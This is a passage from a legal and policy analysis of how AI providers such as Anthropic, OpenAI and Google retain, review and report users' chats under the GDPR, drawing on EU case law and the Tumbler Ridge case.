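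But Anthropic found both attackers before it ended zero data retention (ZDR) for its strongest models. The cases therefore support the storage it already had, but don't show that it also needed to store prompts from banks and hospitals with ZDR contracts. Cases in which attackers used keys stolen from such customers would be better evidence. Anthropic says it has seen thefts of enterprise credentials, but not how many involved ZDR customers.

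Mandiant, Google's incident response company, reported in *M-Trends 2025* that intruders it investigated in 2024 had spent a median of 11 days in a network before anyone detected them. If attacks using AI models take as long, a seven-day retention window would often miss the start. The comparison is rough because the time an intruder spends in a network is not the same as the time over which an attacker sends prompts, and AI agents may shorten both.

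According to SecurityBrief Asia, when Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it gave reducing false positives in its filters as another reason for storing conversations. Fewer false positives would benefit users, especially security professionals, whom classifiers often flag. But to correct its filters, a provider mainly needs the requests they blocked and a sample of those they let through, which is much less than all conversations.

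### What storage limitation requires

Under the storage limitation principle in Article 5(1)(e) of the GDPR, personal data may be kept in identifiable form only as long as its purpose requires, with no fixed number of days. Recital 39 adds that this period should be a strict minimum and that the controller should set time limits for deletion or periodic review. Under Article 13, the controller must also tell people the period or, if it cannot give one, the criteria for setting it.

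The provider therefore has to base the retention period on a purpose, and one log usually serves several purposes. Linking related requests may take weeks. An appeal may arrive months after a ban, but it concerns one account and a few messages. To stop a banned user from returning, the provider may need to keep an email address or payment identifier for years, but hardly any of the conversation. If it keeps the whole log for the longest of these periods, it keeps most of the text for a purpose that does not need it.

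For each purpose, the provider must then ask whether something less intrusive would work about as well. It could keep classifier scores and task categories for 30 days but the text for only seven, or keep the full text only of conversations that scored above a low threshold. Either option may discard details needed to recognize a kind of attack that nobody had thought of when the provider decided what to keep. A provider can cite that risk to justify keeping more text, but it should be able to point to cases where such details mattered.

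Storage limitation applies until data no longer identify anyone, and removing names is not enough to achieve that. The letter from Ghent names a manager, describes a dismissal and mentions an illness, so anybody from the office could recognise its author without seeing an account number.

The Court of Justice applied the principle strictly in *Digi* (C-77/21), where a Hungarian internet company had copied customer data into a test database and forgotten to delete it after the tests. About a year and a half after the company made the copy, an ethical hacker accessed the data of some 322,000 people. The copy may have been compatible with the purpose for which the data was collected, but the Court held that Digi could not keep it for longer than the tests and corrections required. By the same reasoning, an AI provider that exports flagged chats to improve a classifier cannot keep the exported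 copy once that work is finished, even if it deletes everything in its main log on time.

German courts publish on a public register that a bankrupt person has been released from their remaining debts, and remove the entry after six months. SCHUFA, a credit agency, copied these entries and kept them for three years, which an industry code approved by a regulator allowed. In *SCHUFA* (C-26/22 and C-64/22), decided on the same day in 2023 as the case about credit scores, the Court held that a credit agency may not keep the information for longer than the public register does. Releasing people from debt is meant to let them take part in economic life again, and the longer storage defeated that purpose.

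The Court said in *SCHUFA* that an industry cannot make a storage period lawful by agreeing on it in a code of conduct. A provider that monitors for misuse therefore cannot defend keeping conversations for 30 days just by showing that its competitors do the same. The rest of the ruling is harder to apply to chat logs, because no public register sets an outer limit on how long they may be kept.

Regulators recommend different retention periods for other kinds of records. In its 2020 guidelines on video cameras, the EDPB said that most operators should delete footage after a few days, and that keeping it beyond 72 hours needs more justification. France's CNIL, in a 2021 recommendation on security logs, suggested keeping them for six months to a year. Security logs are needed for longer because a slow cyberattack can go unnoticed for weeks, while a shop owner usually notices vandalism the next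 morning. But these logs record who opened which file and when, and generally not what the person wrote. Chat logs are as useful to investigators as security logs but reveal private thoughts as a diary does, so neither benchmark fits them well.

### When a user asks for deletion

Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased on any of six grounds, including that the data are no longer necessary, that the provider processed them unlawfully, or that the person successfully objected under Article 21.

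If the man in Ghent asks the provider to erase his chat three days after writing it, the provider can answthat a right to erase logs on request would be most valuable to the attackers it is looking for. This is a strong argument for keeping chats for a short period. It weakens the longer a chat goes unflagged, since the provider has less reason to expect that the chat will ever matter.

In practice, the right to erasure adds little when chats are automatically deleted within 30 days. Article 12 gives a controller up to a month to respond to a request, and by then the chat should be gone. Erasure matters much more for flagged conversations, which may be kept for years. If a reviewer has concluded that the pesticide question came from a worried parent, it is hard to see what overriding ground the provider still has for keeping it as a suspected poisoning.

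The most relevant exception in Article 17(3) lets a controller keep data that are necessary to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. It fits the record of a disputed ban, but it does not justify keeping every chat in case somebody sues. Another exception covers legal obligations, but only those under EU or member state law.

Banned users may want the provider to keep their conversations. Under Article 18, they can require it to keep data that it no longer needs if they need the data for a legal claim. Somebody who wants to challenge a ban in court would need to make that request before the provider deletes the conversation that would clear them.

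### How far the rulings on state-ordered retention apply

The Court of Justice has ruled on mass storage of communications data in cases where governments ordered the storage. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (C-293/12, 2014), it struck down an EU directive that made telephone and internet companies keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where, for six months to two years. The directive covered everyone, including people with no connection to serious crime, and set the period without objective criteria. In *La Quadrature du Net* (C-511/18, 2020), the Court allowed governments to order such general storage only against a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable. The order must be limited in time, and a court or independent body must be able to review it.

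These judgments do not directly restrict a provider that decides to keep its own logs. They interpret the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which is addressed to EU institutions and member states, and the ePrivacy Directive's clause on national laws. A company also has less power than a state, because its log covers one service and its users can go elsewhere.

The judgments still matter in the balancing test for legitimate interests, where the provider must weigh the same rights to privacy and data protection. A record reveals just as much regardless of who ordered its storage. In *Digital Rights Ireland*, the Court found that the directive left the essence of the right to privacy intact because it did not give access to the content of communications, which a log of prompts does contain. In *SpaceNet* (C-793/19, 2022), the Court found a German law incompatible with EU rules even though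 Germany had shortened its storage periods to four weeks for location data and ten weeks for most other records. It reasoned that even a limited period could allow precise conclusions about people's private lives. Thirty days is slightly longer than four weeks, so a provider should not assume that a regulator will regard it as short.

The rulings therefore give the intrusion more weight in the balancing test, but they do not forbid the storage. If they applied in full, a company could keep almost no general logs to fight crime. They would apply much more directly if a government ordered providers to store chats. In *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court reached the same result under the GDPR for a French law that required hosting companies and internet access providers to retain their users' data.

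### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring that all prompts and outputs for its Mythos-class models, its most capable, be stored for 30 days on every platform that offers them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* explains that the change affected only organisations with zero data retention (ZDR), because the company already stored other customers' conversations. Those organisations could keep ZDR for older models but had to turn on storage to use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5.

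Anthropic said it needed the rule to detect attacks spread over many requests. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, the company predicted that customers used to having nothing stored would dislike the change. It also saw a real risk to its business, especially if competitors did not adopt a similar rule, but called the rule essential.

The safeguards published in June were fairly strict. Employees could read a conversation only if Anthropic's systems had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. A small group of approved reviewers used tools that prevented copying, exporting and downloading, and a tamper-proof log recorded each time they opened something. Anthropic automatically deleted the data after 30 days unless they were part of a safety investigation or the law required the company to keep them. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos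 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026), Anthropic also ruled out using the data to train new models or for anything unrelated to safety.

By July, Anthropic had loosened the wording. The page no longer mentioned tools that prevent copying, and it now gave a flag for "potential harm" as just one example of when staff may look at a conversation. More importantly, the exception to deletion now covered conversations that the automated systems had flagged, whether or not anyone was investigating them. Anthropic still describes such cases as rare, but a classifier that wrongly flags 0.1% of conversations, as in the earlier illustration, would exempt about 10,000 innocent ones in every ten million from the 30-day limit. Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* puts the maximum retention period for flagged content at two years.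 Under storage limitation, Anthropic should delete a flagged conversation once a reviewer dismisses the flag, unless it has some other reason to keep it.

Microsoft reacted within a day by limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers assessed the requirement, according to a report by The Verge relayed by Reuters. Windows Central reports that Microsoft was worried a rival company's staff might read customer data and corporate information if Anthropic's systems flagged it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI reasoning, declined to run its verified tests of Fable 5 because it did not want to expose its private questions.

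Regulated professions had more than commercial reasons for caution. In *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This*, Lutkus (2026) warned lawyers that Anthropic would now store privileged documents for at least a month and that its staff might read them. American lawyers have a professional duty to understand the risks of the technology they use, so they could not leave the change to their IT departments. Customers who reached Claude through Amazon's cloud also received conflicting information about who would hold their data, which a hospital, for example, must know to assess a disclosure properly. Anthropic's help page said that the stored data would stay in their AWS environment, but a forum post by TomAnthony, in *AWS Bedrock to require sharing data with Anthropic for Mythos*, quoted Amazon's announcement as saying that the data would leave "AWS's data and security boundary".

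Some descriptions overstated the rule's effects. Willing (2026) writes in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that financial, health and legal firms had been unable to adopt the models because storing the data violates the GDPR and other privacy frameworks. The GDPR does not automatically prohibit storing data for 30 days, but a firm would need a valid basis for letting Anthropic hold its clients' data, and professional secrecy rules may be stricter. Forrester advised that using a Mythos-class model voided an existing zero-retention agreement for that traffic, with no opt-out. That is accurate, but nothing changed for customers that stayed with the older models.

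The rule also makes it harder for Anthropic to claim that it is only a processor, because the controller is supposed to decide the storage period and these customers had chosen zero days. Anthropic could reply that each customer consented by switching storage on, but the customer could not choose seven days, and Anthropic applied the same period to everyone for its own reasons.

On 1 September, after discussions with more than 100 customers, Anthropic announced that it would let them keep the stored text in their own cloud accounts. It said eligible customers could have ZDR on Fable until that system was ready.

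### Why 30 days and not 7 or 90

Anthropic has not publicly explained why it chose 30 days. It most likely extended the limit it already used for ordinary API traffic. Forrester noticed that the number matches one in a White House executive order on sharing new models with the government, and wrote that safety monitoring and potential government visibility had become adjacent concepts. The match is probably a coincidence, because the order concerns access to models before their release, not customers' prompts. Anthropic also called the 30 days a minimum. Storage limitation concerns the maximum, so the longest time Anthropic keeps conversations needs more justification than the minimum.

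No single retention period is obviously right, because attacks vary so much in length. Seven days would probably be enough for best-of-N jailbreaking but looks short for espionage, especially when the first warning comes from a victim who discovers the break-in weeks later. Ninety days would help with slow campaigns and late warnings, but a provider would hold three times as many conversations at any time as under the 30-day rule.

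A provider that already has 30 days of text can test the lower figure without collecting anything new. It would take its confirmed cases of misuse, run the detection system again with only the last seven days visible, and count how many it still finds. To test 90 days, it could keep the text of a small sample of traffic for longer, or record for each confirmed case how far back the investigators wished they could look. The gain from extending the window is then:

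extra cases found per extra conversation stored = (D₂ − D₁) / (N × (T₂ − T₁))

Here D₁ and D₂ are the numbers of cases found with the shorter and longer windows, T₁ and T₂ are the lengths of those windows in days, and N is the number of conversations per day. The following invented figures are for a service with one million conversations a day.

| Window | Conversations stored at any time | Serious cases found | Extra cases per 10 million extra conversations |
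|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7 million | 14 | 20 |
| 30 days | 30 million | 19 | 2.2 |
| 90 days | 90 million | 20 | 0.2 |

With these results, extending retention from seven days to 30 would find five more cases, which would seem reasonable if those cases were serious. Extending it to 90 would find only one more and triple the amount of stored data. That could still be justified if the one case were an attempt to make a biological weapon, but not if it were a scam. If seven days had instead found 19 of the 20 cases, a provider would struggle to justify 30. The provider should also count the false flags at each length, because a longer history contains more harmless coincidences that the system could connect.

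The count should be separate for customers who would otherwise have zero data retention (ZDR). Banks and hospitals with signed contracts are presumably less likely to attack anyone than anonymous users with prepaid cards, so the main danger in their traffic is stolen credentials or an agent that exceeds its instructions. If changes in volume and task type reveal most thefts, Anthropic might need very little of the conversation text.

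Anthropic's later conduct weakens its claim that the rule was necessary for these customers. It called the rule essential in August, then in September offered some of them ZDR on the same class of models, before the replacement was available. Anthropic can partly answer this by pointing out that the offer is temporary, covers only customers' internal business applications, and can be withdrawn in response to misuse. The offer also covers only the Fable models, and the same page lists no such option for Mythos. Still, if Anthropic can accept the risk of a few months without stored text from vetted customers, it needs evidence that it could not have made the same exception in June.

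Based on the public evidence, keeping conversations for 30 days is defensible as a starting point for models that could help with serious attacks, provided that the company meanwhile measures whether it needs to keep them that long. There is too little evidence to justify a permanent rule for every customer. The rule also had little time to produce results. Three days after it took effect, Anthropic withdrew both models because of an American export control order, and according to Lutkus it restored Fable 5 on 1 July. By the September announcement, the rule had covered live traffic for only about nine weeks.

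### The preservation order in *The New York Times v. OpenAI*

A court can override even a well-justified deletion period. The New York Times is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement in a federal court in New York. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The newspaper and other publishers wanted evidence of ChatGPT reproducing their articles, and argued that people who had used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be more likely to delete their chats.

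The order covered conversations that users had deleted, and it applied even where a privacy law required deletion. OpenAI, which normally removed deleted chats within 30 days, objected that the order forced it to break its promises to users, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025, after the parties reached an agreement, but it had to keep the data it had already set aside. The court later ordered it to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, almost all written by people who had nothing to do with the dispute.

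A European user who asked OpenAI to erase their chats that summer would have put the company in a difficult position. Article 17's exception for legal obligations was not available, because it covers only obligations under EU or member state law and the order came from an American court. The exception for legal claims fits better because its wording does not limit it to European courts. But OpenAI would have had to show that keeping this user's chats was necessary for a copyright case in New York, which would have been very hard for most chats.

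The order is a reason for providers to keep less from the beginning. A court can make a provider preserve whatever is in its log on the day of the decision, which exposes three months of users' past conversations if the log covers 90 days, but only a week if it covers seven. A hacker who breaks in gets the same amount. When a provider weighs its interests against its users' under Article 6(1)(f), it should therefore count the risk that others will obtain the conversations, even if its own staff never open them.

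The order did not cover customers with ZDR, and OpenAI said they were unaffected because it never had their data. That protection is strong but may not be complete. In *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), a federal court in California ordered the file-sharing site TorrentSpy to start keeping visitor records that had previously existed only briefly in its servers' memory. A court could try to order an AI provider that stores no prompts to start keeping them.

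## Human review and provider policies compared

Once a provider has stored a conversation, a person can read it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft describe this human review in privacy policies and help pages, which differ on who may read a chat, why, and how long the company keeps it afterwards.

### Who reads the chats

OpenAI lets a limited number of employees and contractors open consumer chats for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, help with a user's problem or a fault in the product, handle legal matters, and improve its models if the user has not opted out. It says it monitors and logs all access and requires these people to complete security and privacy training first.

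A flag is therefore only one of several reasons a person might read a chat. Someone could open the Ghent man's conversation because he asked about pesticide, or because they were rating how well the model writes letters of complaint. He can change a setting to opt out of the rating, but he can't opt out of the review of flagged chats.

A reviewer at OpenAI can confirm a flag, dismiss it, or, in OpenAI's words, "deprioritize" it as low risk. The last option is awkward for the user, because nobody has confirmed the suspicion or ruled it out. OpenAI doesn't say how long a deprioritized flag stays on the account.

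Anthropic's default rule is stricter: employees cannot read conversations, according to its page on consumer data, unless users share them as feedback or designated members of the safety team need to see them to enforce the usage rules. However, Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* says that a small number of staff involved in model training also have access to chats from users who allow training. According to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to company policies, the privacy policy that took effect on 8 July 2026 added investigating abuse and rule violations to the purposes for which Anthropic may share personal data with service providers. This wording would allow contractors to read flagged chats, but it does not prove that they do, because a service provider may be a software company with no human readers.

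Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (October 2026) says that human reviewers, including some from outside companies, check a subset of chats to improve Google's services and deal with violations of its terms. Users can stop the reviews for improvement by turning off the "Keep activity" setting or using temporary chats. Safety reviews continue in both cases.

### What reviewers can learn about the user

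A reviewer rarely needs to know a user's name to judge whether a question about pesticide is dangerous. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to service providers. Anthropic removes the link to the user ID before staff review chats for training and before it uses flagged chats to train its safety models. It may restore the link to enforce its rules. According to ConductAtlas, the July policy extended this power from enforcing the usage policy to enforcing the terms of service as well.

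A provider must be able to restore the link between a chat and its account, since it cannot ban an account it cannot find. Under the GDPR, this makes the chats pseudonymised, and they remain personal data for Anthropic. In *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P, 2025), an EU agency had passed comments to a consulting firm under coded references. The Court of Justice held that such comments are not necessarily personal data for a recipient that cannot identify the commenters, but that the agency still had to tell commenters in advance who would receive their comments. By the same reasoning, a provider has to disclose its use of contractors even if they never see an account name.

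Even with the account name removed, a chat still contains everything that people wrote about themselves. In August 2025, Business Insider reported that contractors reviewing chats with Meta's AI to improve the product had often seen users' names, phone numbers and email addresses. The same problem arises in misuse reviews.

A provider could show the reviewer a conversation in stages. The reviewer would first see the flagged message and a few lines around it, with names blanked out, and could open more if the question remained unclear. A random number assigned to each account would let the reviewer compare behaviour across chats without seeing the account itself, which only the person who carries out a ban needs. Staged review would be slower than opening the full conversation straight away, and the relevant passage might still include the mention of depression. But it would be easier to defend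 under data minimisation, because most flags turn out to be harmless.

### Reviewers in other countries

OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (June 2026) names an Irish company as the controller for users in the European Economic Area (EEA), the EU and three neighbouring countries. It says OpenAI processes their data in the United States and other countries where its affiliates and vendors operate. OpenAI also says it may send portions of content to service providers for annotation and safety work. The person reading the Ghent man's letter may therefore be far outside the EU.

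If a separate company outside the EEA can view the letter, even without downloading it, EU regulators treat this as a transfer of personal data. OpenAI's American parent counts as separate from the Irish controller. The transfer needs a mechanism such as an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects data well enough, or standard contractual clauses, which bind the recipient to European rules. OpenAI and Anthropic rely on both. Because the clauses don't bind the recipient's government, the exporting company must also check whether local law undermines them.

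Providers could keep more of their human review in Europe. According to Microsoft's 2025 documentation for Azure OpenAI, its cloud service for OpenAI's models, employees located in the EEA reviewed flagged content from deployments there. Providers also need reviewers who can distinguish an angry joke from a threat in languages such as Flemish, and many people with that skill live in Belgium. Keeping review in Europe is harder for a small company that needs nerve agent specialists available at any hour, but it could still have local reviewers read flagged content first and send only the unresolved cases abroad.

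### Consumer policies compared

The table covers personal accounts. "Silent" means that the company's notice gives no rule on the point.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default retention | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days (November 2026) | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days (July 2026) | 18 months; users can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit (October 2026) |
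| Flagged content | Longer after a ban, with no period given (June 2026) | Up to 2 years (July 2026) | Up to 3 years once a person has reviewed it; longer if needed against abuse (October 2026) |
| Classifier scores | Silent (June 2026) | Up to 7 years if the chat is flagged (July 2026) | Silent (October 2026) |
| Human review | Staff and contractors, for four reasons (December 2026) | Designated safety staff (July 2026); training staff if the user allows training (August 2026) | Staff and contractors, for safety and improvement (October 2026) |
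| What survives deletion or a temporary chat | Temporary chats for up to 30 days; anything needed for security or legal reasons (November 2026) | Flagged chats; feedback for 5 years (July 2026) | Temporary chats for 72 hours; reviewed chats for up to 3 years (October 2026) |
| Legal basis for safety monitoring | A legal obligation if one exists, otherwise legitimate interests; vital interests in emergencies (June 2026) | Mainly legitimate interests, legal obligation and vital interests (July 2026) | Legitimate interests (October 2026) |
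| Flagged chats used for training | Silent on flagged chats; users can opt out of training (June 2026) | Yes, for safety purposes, even after an opt-out (July 2026) | Yes, to update safety classifiers (October 2026) |

Microsoft's consumer Copilot also keeps conversation history for 18 months and lets users opt out of training, according to a January 2026 version of Microsoft's privacy page. An updated Copilot app, available since August, has a separate privacy FAQ.

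Anthropic publishes the most precise retention periods, but the seven years for scores are hard to justify. If its classifier flags the Ghent man's chat in December 2026, Anthropic may delete the text two years later and keep the score until December 2033. For the last five years, nobody could check whether the score was right. A provider might want old scores to recognise a banned user who returns, or to measure how a classifier has changed. But the first purpose applies only to people it banned, and for the second it could keep statistics that aren't linked to anyone. An automated flag is enough to start both periods, so they also apply to people flagged by mistake, unless the company clears the record after a review.

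Google's rule has a different flaw. The storage period depends on whether a person read the chat, not on what they found. Once a reviewer has read a chat, Google can keep it for up to three years, along with related data such as language, device type and location, and the user can't delete it. This holds even if the reviewer decides that the pesticide question was innocent. Google also doesn't spell out how this rule fits with the 72-hour storage period for temporary chats. If a safety reviewer opens a temporary chat on the second day, the three-year rule would seem to apply.

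Google's 72-hour limit also bears on how long providers need to keep conversations to detect misuse. OpenAI may keep temporary chats for up to 30 days for safety purposes, according to its *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, while Google keeps them for only three, even though its models are also among the most capable. Google may be accepting weaker detection in these chats, or it may rely on scores that it keeps after deleting the text. Neither explanation proves that 30 days is too long, but OpenAI should be able to say what it finds between the fourth day and the thirtieth.

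The policies agree much more on the legal basis. All three companies rely on legitimate interests, as expected given the weaknesses of the alternatives. OpenAI lists legal obligation first, although in practice that basis covers little more than incident reports and valid legal demands. Its table of legal bases does not name an Article 9 exception for health data or political opinions in the chats the company monitors.

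Anthropic discloses in its privacy policy that it trains on flagged chats, but it is less open about this elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* tells users they can control whether their conversations "are used to improve Anthropic's AI models" and does not mention the exception for flagged chats. ThePrint, an Indian news site, pointed out the exception in its report on the July policy. The exception is defensible if Anthropic uses the chats only to correct its classifiers. But the policy also allows Anthropic to use them for safety research and internal "generative models", which may reproduce text from their training data.

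### Business access

OpenAI and Anthropic both normally delete business customers' API text within 30 days, but a flag makes a large difference. Anthropic applies the same two years for text and seven years for scores to business customers as to consumers, so one false flag on a law firm's request could keep a client's confidential letter on file long after the normal deletion date. (Its separate 30-day rule for its strongest models concerned customers with ZDR.)

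OpenAI offers approved customers two ways to keep their text out of its abuse-monitoring logs. Modified Abuse Monitoring excludes the text from the logs but leaves other storage in place, such as saved conversations that the customer's software needs. Zero Data Retention does the same and also switches off optional storage in the main chat interfaces. Some features, such as file uploads, always store data, even if the customer's contract specifies Zero Data Retention.

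Microsoft has a setting with almost the same name on Azure, where its abuse monitoring can include human review by default. Under the company's 2025 documentation, customers approved for modified abuse monitoring could have both prompt storage and human review switched off. Microsoft had already opted its own office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, out of human review on Azure, according to an older version of its documentation. Microsoft could argue that it already knows its office customers and can check requests in real time, but many other businesses could argue the same.

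Even under zero data retention (ZDR), OpenAI keeps suspected child abuse images for manual review, and it may store encrypted intermediate calculations on its graphics processors for up to 24 hours to speed up repeated requests. It is less clear whether OpenAI keeps classifier outputs, because it describes them as metadata derived from customer content, and ZDR excludes only customer content from the logs. If OpenAI withdraws ZDR from a customer to investigate a severe risk, it may store the content that its classifiers flag and let staff read it, but the customer's other content stays out of the logs.

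OpenAI will store a customer's text at rest in the EEA or Switzerland only if the customer has ZDR, Modified Abuse Monitoring or one of two other special arrangements, which excludes customers on the ordinary 30-day log. A small Belgian company that has not been approved for one of these arrangements cannot rely on OpenAI's regional storage for its prompts.

Google gives customers more control over retention. In Workspace, its office suite, administrators can keep Gemini app chats indefinitely or choose a retention period such as 3 months, 18 months or 3 years. If they turn conversation history off, new chats stay in the user's account for up to 72 hours.

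### What providers must tell users in advance

When a controller collects people's data, Article 13 of the GDPR requires it to tell them, among other things, the purposes and legal basis, the recipients or categories of recipients, any transfers abroad, and the storage period or the criteria for setting it. The three companies make the basic fact of monitoring clear enough. OpenAI, for example, says it monitors "any Content submitted or exchanged on our platforms".

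Storage periods are the weakest part of OpenAI's notice. OpenAI says it may keep content or accounts it has banned "for to protect our services", where a number seems to be missing after "for". The notice also lists general factors, such as the sensitivity of the data and the risk of harm. The EU regulators' transparency guidelines say that promising to keep data as long as necessary for legitimate purposes is not enough, and that people should be able to work out the period for their own situation, which a banned user could not do from OpenAI's list.

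A provider can fix these gaps without helping attackers. Attackers would learn very little from knowing that the company deletes a dismissed flag after 30 days, or that contractors in a particular country do the first review. Trigger phrases and thresholds would help them more, but Article 13 does not require a provider to publish those for ordinary monitoring.

Both OpenAI and Google advise users not to enter information they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. The advice is honest but hard to follow, because someone asking about depression has to mention it. The warning also does little to strengthen the provider's case in the balancing test.

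Research suggests that many users do not understand what happens to their chats. *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2024) reports interviews with 19 users of chatbots such as ChatGPT. They constantly traded privacy against usefulness and convenience, but mistaken ideas about how the systems work limited their grasp of the risks. The sample is too small to show how common such mistakes are. Reading providers' privacy policies may not help much. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), by King, Klyman and colleagues, examines those of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and finds that the policies often leave out essential information.

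Article 14 covers data that a company gets from somebody other than the person concerned, such as the Ghent man's description of his manager. A provider can't notify everyone its users mention, and Article 14 exempts it from doing so where that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. The provider must then protect those people's interests in other ways, including by publishing the information it would have given them. Anthropic has a separate privacy policy for non-users, but it focuses on model training.

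Article 14 matters more when companies share suspicions about users. OpenAI receives information from "security and safety partners" and reserves the right to share user data with "industry peers" to detect illegal activity or protect the public, among other reasons. If another company gave OpenAI the Ghent man's email address and identified him as a suspected poisoner, OpenAI would normally have to tell him within a month and name the source. It could withhold this information for as long as telling him would seriously impair the investigation, but that would be much harder to justify once a reviewer had cleared him.

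### Whether users can learn of a flag or a review

Providers do not generally tell users when their conversations are flagged. According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (May 2026), the company may warn users about potential violations, and may notify them with details and reasons when it takes enforcement action. The page does not mention notifying users of a flag or of a review that leads to no action. A parent who has linked their account to a teenager's may get an alert about acute distress, but not the conversation itself.

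A policy that says a company "may" tell users why it restricted their account could be too weak in the EU. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires hosting services to give users a statement of reasons when they suspend an account for content that breaks their terms. It is still unclear whether a private chat with a model counts as hosting.

Article 15 gives users the right to request a copy of their personal data, which should include a classifier score linked to their account and probably the reviewer's notes. In *Nowak* (C-434/16, 2017), the Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam script were the candidate's personal data because they expressed an opinion about the candidate's performance. A note that the Ghent man "may be planning to poison a colleague" similarly expresses an opinion about him.

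In *Pankki S* (C-579/21, 2023), a Finnish man who was both an employee and a customer of a bank learned that colleagues had looked at his customer data, and asked who had done so, when and why. The Court held that he was entitled to the dates and purposes of each consultation. He had no general right to the employees' names, since they had acted on the bank's instructions, but he could get them if he needed them to exercise his rights effectively and the employees' rights were taken into account.

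A chatbot user should therefore be able to find out that someone read a conversation on a particular date to investigate suspected misuse. OpenAI says it logs all access, so it should have the dates. If a contractor read the conversation, the user can also rely on *Österreichische Post* (C-154/21, 2023), which entitles people to the actual identity of the companies that received their data, unless those companies cannot be identified or the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive.

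The right could also act as a check on automated bans. In ConductAtlas's copy of its policy, Anthropic states that it makes no solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. That statement would be hard to defend if a banned user requested the access records and they showed that nobody had opened the conversation before the ban.

Anthropic promises to answer requests within a month, or up to three months for complex ones, as the GDPR allows. By then, an unflagged chat that the user has deleted may be gone. If Google has disconnected a reviewed chat from the user's account, it may reply under Article 11 that it can no longer identify whose chat it is. The user could supply extra information to help find it, but the Ghent man would then have to send Google the letter again to learn whether anyone had read it.

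Providers also have reasons to refuse access requests. The right to a copy must not harm the rights of others, which protects reviewers, users who write about other people, and, to some extent, trade secrets. If the Ghent man's manager asked for every chat that mentioned himself, the provider should not hand over a letter that reveals the Ghent man's illness. National laws can also restrict access to protect criminal investigations. In the UK, a company can withhold data to the extent that disclosure would be likely to prejudice the prevention or detection of crime. This is a good reason not to tell a suspected poisoner about an open investigation, but it does not cover every flag in the system. A refusal can also reveal the suspicion, so a provider would need to word its answers carefully.

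A provider could tell users about a human review after it has dismissed the flag, when there is no longer an investigation to protect. Most recipients would be innocent, and they could ask the provider to delete the record. But an attacker who had invented a cover story would learn that it had worked. That seems a good reason not to send notices about biological weapons flags, but it is a much weaker one for suspected spam or a crude threat, where the attacker would gain little.

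## Reporting users to the police

When a reviewer concludes that a user may be planning violence, the provider can close the account, but the user can open another or carry on without a chatbot. The police can visit the person and look for weapons. Providers largely decide for themselves when to call the police. In 2025, OpenAI decided not to call them in a case that ended in a mass shooting.

### Tumbler Ridge

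Over several days in June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. An automated system flagged the account, and reviewers considered whether it had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that the company had banned the account in June but had not referred it because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold (O'Leary, 2026).

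OpenAI's staff were divided over whether to alert the police. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* relays a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees discussed it and that management decided against it. Some of those employees wanted to make the report, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, in which the law firm Edelson calls on OpenAI to disclose what it knew. Fortune (2026), however, attributes the decision to the group itself. Who made the decision matters because British Columbia alleges in a lawsuit that the review team recommended a referral and the company's leaders refused.

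On 10 February 2026, eight months after the ban, Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. The Standard reports that 27 others were injured. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the shooting. Once the shooter's name was public, the company discovered a second account, which its system for detecting banned users had missed.

Outsiders cannot check the reviewers' judgment because the chats are not public. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, reports that OpenAI turned down the province's request for them. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, writes that the shooter relied heavily on ChatGPT to plan the attack, but the public record doesn't establish that. The reviewers may have missed a plan, or there may have been no plan to find in June 2025. Since the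 attack came eight months later, a reviewer could have applied an imminence test correctly and still not called the police.

In her letter of 26 February, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible and that mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 to the police. OpenAI began making these changes "several months" before the letter, so probably before the shooting, but O'Leary doesn't mention any review of accounts it had already banned. A provider that loosens its criteria should reconsider recent bans, which it can do only if it still has the conversations.

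OpenAI also promised Canada a direct contact point for police and regular checks of its classifiers' thresholds. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that "an apology is necessary to recognize the harm and irreversible loss".

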